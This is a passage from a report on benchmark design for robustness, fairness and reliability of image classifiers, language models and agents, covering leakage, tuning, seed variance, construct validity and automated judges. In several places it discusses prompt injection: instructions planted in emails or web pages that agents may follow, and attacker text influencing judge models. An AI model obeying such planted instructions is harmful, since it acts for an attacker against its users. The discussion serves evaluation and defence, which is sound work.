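The rules have to specify which data developers may use to choose their settings. A sensible rule allows the training sites and one named validation site, and requires developers to list any other data they used, including pretraining data where they know it. Organisers can publish the types of attack, because a defence that works only while the attack is secret offers little protection, but they should keep a few corruptions secret so that developers can't train on them.

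Organisers should draw the random seeds after the developer has submitted the code, and count every run towards the score. If results are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who may pick the best run gains that much without improving the system.

The simplest rule for attacks is that developers must give the organisers access to gradients to enter the main robustness ranking. Some companies will offer only a model's outputs. The platform can still test these models with attacks that use only outputs, but a weaker attack usually gives a higher robust accuracy, so the report should list these models separately.

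Organisers should limit attacks by the number of calls to the model rather than by running time. If every attack gets ten minutes, a model that is ten times slower faces a tenth of the attack steps and looks safer than it is. Organisers should set a separate limit on how long a model may take to classify a picture. They should also limit the computing used for training, or the ranking will partly reflect who could afford the longest training.

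Cheaper tests can reduce the cost, provided that organisers check them against the expensive ones. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a score that requires no attack at all. It uses the model's last internal layer to compare the average distance between classes, $d_{\text{between}}$, with the average spread within a class, $d_{\text{within}}$:

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{between}}-d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

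Negative values count as zero. On ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, this took about 12 seconds of computing per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. Talluri reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two, but the scores listed in the paper give 0.87. The listed scores put three of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. The models in each of those pairs were within 0.6 points of each other under AutoAttack, but one pair was the top two models.

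The score thus helps organisers decide which models to attack first, but not which model wins. Even that use might not extend beyond this sample, because all ten models had been trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network can separate its classes very well and still have almost no robust accuracy. Organisers should run both tests on every leading model and on a random sample of the rest, publish how often the tests disagree, and rank models only by their results under attack.

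### Tuning to the test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, explains how a popular benchmark can lose its value without anyone cheating. Researchers keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the others, so the field's methods gradually fit that particular test.

Some of the gain in score from repeated submissions is due to chance. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 1,000 pictures. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 82.8% on average, and the extra 2.8 points will disappear on new pictures. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but developers who study their results between submissions can increase it again.

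Organisers can detect tuning by collecting a new test set from the same sites and running it on both recent entrants and reference models from before the benchmark's release. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove tuning, because the new pictures may be harder. If the reference models lose 3 points on the new set and the recent entrants lose 7, the extra 4 points are a reasonable estimate of how much tuning has inflated the recent scores.

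The main safeguard is a hidden test set that stays on the organisers' computers. Each developer gets a few submissions a year and sees only rounded scores. Even rounded scores reveal a little about the hidden data, so organisers need to renew it. They could replace a third of the pictures each year and publish the retired ones, which lets outsiders look for wrong labels. They should also run the reference models on every version, so that readers can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a weaker model.

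### Leaked test data

Leakage occurs when a model trains on the test examples or close copies of them. Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published on the site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none published later. They also cite a 2024 study that found reports of overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 language models.

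The same comparison by date works for other tasks. If a pretrained model does much better on records from before its training ended, its training data may have included them. A change in the population could also explain the gap, so the organisers should run a model trained only on the benchmark's own data as a control. If the control does equally well on old and new records, leakage is the more likely explanation.

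Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some examples private from the start and testing for leakage as part of the benchmark. For a grade-school mathematics benchmark, they also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text, to the files. Developers can search for the string to find the test and remove it from their training data, and organisers can check whether a language model can complete the string. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

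Hidden test data can leak during evaluation. If a company offers its model only over the internet, the organisers have to send the test inputs to the company, which could store them. Organisers should use a separate test set for such models and retire it after one round.

### Attack suites that newer attacks defeat

Leaks and tuning inflate new results, and a better attack can show that older results were also too high. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, an attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. He also cites work on diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before the model classifies it. The defence had seemed robust because researchers computed its gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes.

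A suite can also become outdated because it covers too few kinds of change. Talluri tested ten models with three types of pixel budget and with attacks that move pixels or change a picture's meaning. Average robust accuracy over all types was 12.3 points lower than under the usual ℓ∞ budget, and accuracy under the worst type was 23.5 points lower. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, but the detailed results give 11.2.) The exact sizes of these gaps depend on how large the other budgets were. Stronger evidence is that models trained for ℓ∞ attacks were consistently most vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels.

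Talluri's software also includes a warning for gradient masking, and this warning identified 92% of 12 known cases. He chose the warning threshold on those same 12 cases, so the figure is probably too high for new defences. The warning also goes off when gradients are large, although a masked gradient is often close to zero. A safer check is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't, as AutoAttack's developers do.

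The best way to find out whether an attack suite is outdated is to pay people to find attacks it misses. Once a year, organisers could invite researchers to attack the five leading models and offer a prize for the largest drop in robust accuracy. They should add any attack that succeeds on several models to the suite. The runner then has to retest every stored model, because otherwise a new model would look worse than an old one simply for having faced a stronger suite. Every robust accuracy should be listed with the version of the suite used to measure it.

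### Different runs, different results

Training the same method twice gives two different models. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments 100 times each, changing only the random seed. ResNet-20, a small image network, averaged 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200 passes through the data, and its best and worst runs were 1.2 percentage points apart. After ten passes, the average was 75.9% and the range was 11 points.

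That range of 1.2 points implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.24. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.6 points, and with ten runs it is ±0.17. Three runs are enough for most of a leaderboard, but organisers should add more where methods have similar scores.

Even ten runs are usually too few to include a rare bad one. In Coakley and Gundersen's image experiments, one run in 100 on average was a low outlier, and in their experiments on forecasting, such as predicting electricity use or traffic, it was nearly three in 100. Three runs have only a 3% chance of including a one-in-100 failure, and a 95% chance takes about 300 runs. The image experiments showed no reliable relation between a method's average accuracy and how much its results varied, and larger models weren't consistently steadier. A high-ranking method can therefore still give a poor result to a hospital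 that trains it once, so the hospital should test the particular model it intends to use.

Overall accuracy can also hide large changes in accuracy on part of the data. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier work in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Accuracy on groups of people may vary in the same way, especially for small groups. The benchmark should therefore report the gap between groups for every run. If one run favours men by 5 points and the next favours women by 5, the average gap is zero even though both models treat the groups unequally.

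### Scores that mostly measure general capability

A score can be repeatable and free of leaks and still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an X-ray classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs but had mostly learned to spot the chest drains used to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when X-rays showing drains were excluded. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can also reproduce the same score every time while covering only part of its subject. Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

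The easiest check is to enter programs that can't do the task. Wang, Han and colleagues did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) with R-Judge, which asks a language model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

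$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A combined benchmark should permanently list a few such programs, including one that always gives the same answer and one that guesses at random. In the previous section, a program that always gives the same answer won when scores were ratios to clean accuracy. Listing that program would have revealed the flaw in the scoring rule immediately.

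A subtler problem arises when a robustness or safety score rises with a model's general capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for presenting general improvements as progress on safety. To check for this problem, they standardise each model's results on a set of ordinary capability tests and combine them into the weighted sum on which the models differ most, which serves as a capability score. They then calculate the rank correlation between this score and the safety score. For image classifiers, they use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

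MT-Bench, which rates how well chatbots answer in conversation, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average of 0.68 between two capability tests. Fixed collections of adversarial text also correlated strongly with capability, while bias tests and attacks computed separately for each model correlated much less. A likely reason is that a fixed collection contains attacks on older models, which are just difficult questions for a newer model. A combined benchmark should therefore compute its attacks on each model.

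Accuracy under natural shift will often fail this check because of the straight-line relationships described earlier. It is still useful to a hospital, but calling it "shift robustness" is misleading. Organisers should call it "accuracy at new hospitals" and print effective robustness beside it, so that a developer whose larger model improves only the accuracy score can't claim to have found a better way of handling shift.

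Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, offer a more general test, which they tried on 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. It asks whether a benchmark agrees more with tests of its stated subject or with tests of some other subject. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two benchmarks over the same models, the relabelling statistic is

$$T=\text{mean}\,|\rho|_{\text{other subject}}-\text{mean}\,|\rho|_{\text{stated subject}}$$

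A positive $T$ suggests that the benchmark has the wrong label. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests ($T$ = 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

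Organisers could run this test on each of their own scores every year, with clean accuracy on several tasks as the other subject. If a new attack test has an average correlation of 0.55 with other attack tests and 0.75 with clean accuracy, $T$ is 0.20, and the organisers should look at individual examples to see what the models get wrong. They should compute the interval by resampling whole families of models, as Desai and colleagues did, because versions of the same model aren't independent evidence.

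The test has two weaknesses. Low agreement between tests of the same property can mean that the property has several parts, such as resistance to different kinds of attack. Tests can also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that results for gender and race within one bias benchmark agreed more than results for gender in two different benchmarks. Blur and static tests on the same skin images may agree for a similar reason, so the benchmark needs at least two unrelated tasks for each threat to distinguish a general property of a model from a quirk of one dataset.

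All these correlations also have to be calculated across many models to be reliable. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks when they tested seven models, but the correlation went from −0.64 to +0.02 when they tested 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A handful of entrants is therefore too few to establish what a new benchmark's scores measure, so its organisers should run a few dozen published models through the platform before opening the leaderboard.

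## Applying the design to language models and agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from classifiers, which give each input one of a few fixed answers. A language model writes text, and an agent is a language model that also acts through software tools, for example by searching a database or issuing a refund. The four dimensions apply to both, but each needs new tests, and some of the earlier definitions do not fit.

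### Translating the four dimensions

| Dimension | Test for a language model or agent | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Typing errors, reworded requests, tools that time out | Whether the task still succeeds |
| Distribution shift | New subject areas, events after training, changed interfaces | Whether the task still succeeds |
| Adversaries | Hostile prompts from a user, instructions planted in a web page or email | Whether the attacker's goal happens, and whether the user's task still gets done |
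| Fairness | The same request with only the person's group changed | Whether the decision or the quality of the answer changes |

Every condition in a language-model benchmark needs repeated runs. A trained classifier normally gives the same picture the same answer every time, but an agent may grant a refund on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off random word sampling wherever the model's developer allowed it, but still ran every task five times because rounding differences and server load can change the output.

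Image noise has a natural scale, such as its standard deviation, but rewording has none. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. If a paraphrase drops a condition such as "only if the fare is refundable", the right action changes too, so people need to check a sample of the paraphrases. The test for label noise in training hardly applies here, because organisers can't retrain a commercial model on mislabelled data. They have to leave that result blank, as in the model track described earlier.

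Distribution shift is in one respect easier to test with agents than with images, because an evaluator can give an agent the same task before and after a change. For example, the evaluator can rename the fields in an airline's database, repeat a set of booking tasks, and count those that fail only after the change. An image from a new hospital has no matching version from before the shift. Shifts to new subject areas are harder to test, since few outsiders know what a model saw in pretraining.

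The adversarial part of the design transfers least well to language models. An image benchmark can limit how much an attacker changes the pixels, because a tiny change does not alter the right answer. A hostile prompt can be any text, so there is no equivalent limit $\varepsilon$ and no standard attack comparable to AutoAttack. Organisers can instead limit the number of attempts, which matters a lot because an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The benchmark also has to score ordinary tasks, because an agent could resist instructions planted in emails by ignoring every email, which would make it useless as an assistant.

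One way to test fairness is to change only a name, a pronoun or a dialect in the prompt and see whether the model's decision changes. However, decisions can also vary between identical prompts. If a model approves a borderline loan in 90% of runs, two runs of the same application will disagree 18% of the time, so a 20% disagreement after a name change is very little evidence of bias. It is better to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates. Even then, the test may not isolate the effect of the group, because names also suggest age, class and region. In medicine, a person's sex can change the correct advice, so a different answer may be appropriate. Changing a name also doesn't test the requests that members of a group really send, which may differ in subject and style. Where a model makes decisions about real people, the benchmark still needs to measure equalized odds.

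### From broad suites to separate leaderboards

In 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford released HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), which compared 30 models on 16 core tasks with seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, calibration, robustness and fairness. HELM reused its accuracy questions to test robustness, by adding typing errors, and fairness, by changing dialects or names. It is the closest of the older suites to the design in this report, although it included no adversarial attacks.

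DecodingTrust (2023) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including adversarial robustness, unfamiliar data, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 was generally more trustworthy on ordinary tests but easier to misuse with hostile prompts, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. TrustLLM (2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets and covered noise, distribution shift, adversaries and fairness. It mostly used different data for each, so it couldn't measure how they interact.

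MMDT extends DecodingTrust to models that handle images, and TrustGen, from the TrustLLM team, generates fresh test cases instead of relying on a fixed set. Stanford now has separate leaderboards for safety (HELM Safety, 2024) and general ability (HELM Capabilities, 2025). Separate leaderboards are easier to maintain, but they no longer apply several measures to the same questions, which was HELM's most useful feature for a combined benchmark.

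AILuminate, from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, is closer to a product safety test. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts, half of them hidden, covering 12 categories of hazard such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. It grades a chatbot from "Poor" to "Excellent", mostly by comparing its rate of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system. If the reference system's rate is 2%, a model with a rate between 1% and 3% gets a "Good". "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference system's rate. In October 2025 MLCommons added a trial version of a jailbreak benchmark, which compares a model's safety with and without attacks. AILuminate doesn't measure whether a model does useful work, or whether it does so equally well for different groups.

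### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs raise a question that single-run accuracy hides, which is whether a model fails occasionally on everything or always on the same few tasks. Two measures separate these cases. If a model succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k\qquad\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Here are two invented agents with the same accuracy, averaged over many tasks:

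| Agent | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten and never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent is better if something can pick the right answer from four attempts, as a test suite can for a computer program. The second is much easier to deploy, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

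In practice an evaluator has $n$ runs of a task, of which $c$ succeeded, and estimates pass^k as the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With five successes in six runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because chance variation in the measured success rate raises the average of its fourth power.

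Pass^k became known through τ-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites τ-bench results in which agents scored 60% on a single run but only 25% when several runs all had to succeed.

### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, go further than repeated success. They adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries into twelve measures:

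| Property | Measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Compare repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed interfaces, reworded requests | Divide accuracy under the change by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with the result |
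| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | Have a language model judge the record of the agent's actions |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. With those tasks removed, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results better, since an agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

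If $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$ over the repeated runs, outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten, so evaluators should compare agents only on equal numbers of runs.

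The measures of actions separate which actions an agent takes from the order in which it takes them. If one run consists of "search, read, edit" and another of "read, search, edit", the mix is identical but two of the three positions differ. Agents were much more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order. Varying order matters more to an auditor who has to follow what happened than to a customer who only wants the right flight.

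Predictability also has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it got wrong. That requires discrimination, the ability to give successes more confidence than failures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

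Most models handled tool faults and changed interfaces well, although the tests covered only some of the changes an agent would meet in use. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied a lot between models. This is useful for a combined benchmark, because the most ordinary test separated the agents best. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than small ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

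The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99 for safety, which could raise its average. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. The study doesn't include attacks or compare groups.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* publicly tracks these results by benchmark and by developer. According to the tracker, an agent's scores can differ substantially between the two sets of tasks, so one set isn't enough. The airline set is also small, with only 26 tasks. For an agent with 60% accuracy, five runs of the set give an interval of ±8 points if every run is independent, but ±19 if each task has the same outcome in all five runs.

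### Repeats, rewording and tool faults together

Rabanser and colleagues change one thing at a time. Gupta's ReliabilityBench combines them in a reliability surface:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\text{pass}^k\text{ on task }\tau\text{, reworded at level }\varepsilon\text{, with tool faults at level }\lambda\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures rewording, not an attack budget. At 0.1 the benchmark swaps synonyms, reorders conditions and changes date formats. At 0.2 it also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and includes corrections partway through. The level is a sum of weights that Gupta assigned to these changes, so 0.2 isn't measurably twice as hard as 0.1.

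The fault level $\lambda$ is easier to interpret. At 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls time out, hit a usage limit, or return incomplete or outdated data. A travel booking takes about five calls, so roughly 62% of bookings meet at least one fault ($1-0.825^5$). An agent that gave up at every fault would complete at most 38%. If each fault were temporary and the agent retried each failed call once, it could complete about 86%. The test therefore measures, in large part, how well an agent retries.

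Success depends on the final state of the system, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat on the right flight. The agent may reach that state through any sequence of actions, and neither a person nor another model has to judge the text.

Gupta ran 1,280 episodes on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Both are well behind current models. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the higher rewording level, averaged over both fault levels. GPT-4o did about equally well at 82 times the price.

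Several of the finer conclusions rest on very few episodes. Usage limits appeared to be the most harmful fault, with 93.75% success compared with 96.25% for a mixture of faults, but each figure comes from 80 episodes, so the difference is two failures. Gupta concludes that a simple agent copes better than one that reflects on its mistakes, but the simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be chance. Gupta also advises expecting 70–80% success in use from a model that scores 90% on a benchmark, which goes beyond these results.

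The design is better than the data. A grid of rewording and fault levels contains the four results an evaluator needs to calculate an interaction. Gupta reports 84.0% success with both problems at their highest tested level, but no whole number of successes in the 80 episodes that each model ran in that setting gives that percentage, so it can't support a precise estimate. The experiments also never went beyond $k=2$, which leaves one axis of the surface almost untested.

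### Easy questions, sixteen answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests current models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families include pictures, 57 are text only, and 432 prompts stay private.

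The main score is stricter than getting all four variants right once. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, which makes 16 correct answers. The top five of 18 models got 96–98% of prompts right on a single try, and all five could solve every family at least once. On the 16-answer score they averaged 85.8%. Faisal gives results for individual models:

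| Model | 16-answer score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families, compared with about 70% ($0.978^{16}$) if its mistakes had fallen at random, so the mistakes cluster in a small number of families. This helps anyone deploying the model, because clustered mistakes are easier to find and avoid. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

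These figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing questions that models fail also tends to select ones with wrong answer keys, as Guo found with ImageNet. Human checks reduce that risk here, because at least three of four people had to answer each original question correctly. Those people averaged 90.8% on one attempt, lower than the best models. Faisal reports no human result for 16 answers, so this test can't show whether people are more reliable than Astra. Astra's score also has an interval of roughly ±4.5 points, because the test has only 136 families.

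### Will better models make this unnecessary?

A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so better models might make separate reliability measures redundant. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would be true at perfect accuracy but argue that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The range of possible results at each accuracy shows how much the extra measures can add:

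| Single-run accuracy | Possible pass^4 | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13–60% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 66–90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 96–99% | 0.96 |

Accuracy of 99% on a short task is high enough to show that a model is consistent across four runs, but accuracy of 60% shows little about consistency. Rojas points out that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would fail most tasks of 23 steps or more. New benchmarks also tend to get harder as models improve, which keeps accuracy on them well below 99%.

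Princeton's main finding, that 24 months of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability, is partly a result of the scoring. The robustness scores are ratios to ordinary accuracy, so, as with the ratios discussed earlier, an agent that completes twice as many reworded tasks gets the same score if its ordinary accuracy also doubles. The Brier score, by contrast, can improve with accuracy alone. An agent that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.79 at 70% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though it is no better at recognising its failures. A buyer should look at pass^k and plain accuracy under each condition before the overall score.

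As models become more accurate, repeated runs of short, easy tasks will probably soon stop being informative. Tests for attacks and for differences between groups will still be needed. For example, a model can answer 99% of ordinary requests correctly and still follow an instruction that an attacker planted in an email.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is reliable but useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose. It makes sense to leave out consistency in the order of an agent's actions, where variety may even help it get around an obstacle, but not consistency in the refunds it gives.

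A more basic difficulty is that engineers define reliability for stated conditions and a stated kind of failure, and open-ended agents have neither. An agent may encounter any web page, and it may get the right result in an unsafe way. Rabanser and colleagues answer that software engineers also counted defects long before they had formal models of reliability, so measurement and definition can develop together. That justifies measuring now, but it also means that a score of 0.9 can't be read as a one-in-ten failure rate in use.

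How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may work well as a coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its suggestions, but be unacceptable as an unattended customer service system.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Databases let an evaluator check a booking automatically, but many answers are free text, and evaluators often have another language model judge them. Princeton's safety scores and AILuminate's grades both depend on automated judges. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) separates a judge's two error rates: false acceptance, in which it passes a bad answer, and false rejection, in which it fails a good one. Write $a$ and $r$ for these rates and $v$ for the true share of bad answers. The measured share is then

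$$m=v(1-a)+(1-v)r$$

Suppose the judge misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. It would flag 3.8% of answers from a reference system that gives 1% bad answers, and 5.3% from a model that gives 3%. The model gives three times as many bad answers as the reference, which would put it on the border between AILuminate's two lowest grades, but it would receive a "Good" because the measured ratio is only 1.4. The measured ratio is lower because false alarms make up most of the flagged answers when violations are rare.

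Like wrong test labels, a judge's errors can create a false gap between groups, for example if the judge wrongly flags good answers more often in one dialect than in another. Evaluators therefore need to measure the judge's error rate separately for each group. They also need a separate rate for each kind of attack, because the judge often reads the same record as the agent and an attacker's text may influence both.

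Running an automated judge several times doesn't establish that its scores are correct. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two automated judges with nine human annotators on 300 answers, and has each judge score every answer three times. The design needs the human ratings because a judge can give the same wrong score all three times.

If the error rates are known, the evaluator can recover the true share of bad answers:

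$$v=\frac{m-r}{1-a-r}$$

In the example above, however, an error of one point in $r$ changes the estimate by about 1.3 points, which is more than the reference system's violation rate. For rare violations, it is safer to have people read every flagged record and a random sample of the rest. With 1,000 runs and a measured rate of 5.3%, they would read 53 flagged records plus the sample. Where possible, organisers should check the final state of the system automatically and use judges only for violations that don't appear in it, such as private data revealed while making a correct booking.

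### What each benchmark leaves out

| Benchmark | Noise | Distribution shift | Adversaries | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Typing errors and similar changes | No | No | Changed dialects, names and pronouns |
| DecodingTrust | No separate test | Unusual styles and recent events | Yes | Yes |
| TrustLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AILuminate | No | No | Hazardous requests, with a separate jailbreak test | No |
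| Rabanser and colleagues | Rewording and tool faults | Artificially changed interfaces | No | No |
| ReliabilityBench | Rewording and tool faults | Changed data formats, as a type of fault | No | No |
| Humanity's First Exam | Repeated runs of reworded and rearranged questions | No | No | No |

The three newest benchmarks measure repeated success much better than the older suites, but none of them includes an attack or compares groups. TrustLLM covers every threat but doesn't test them in combination. An organiser who wants to measure repeated success and cover every threat could start with tasks like τ-bench's, where the final state of a database determines most results, and add the missing tests.

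For example, 200 tasks with two wordings, two interfaces, tool faults on or off, and planted instructions present or absent make 3,200 combinations of task and setting. With five runs of each and two versions of the customer's identity, the total is 32,000 runs. At the two cents per run that Gupta paid for GPT-4o, this would cost about $650, though long tasks on current models could cost far more. Half of that cost comes from comparing groups, because each request needs a second version with its own runs, whereas an evaluator testing a classifier only has to split existing results by group.
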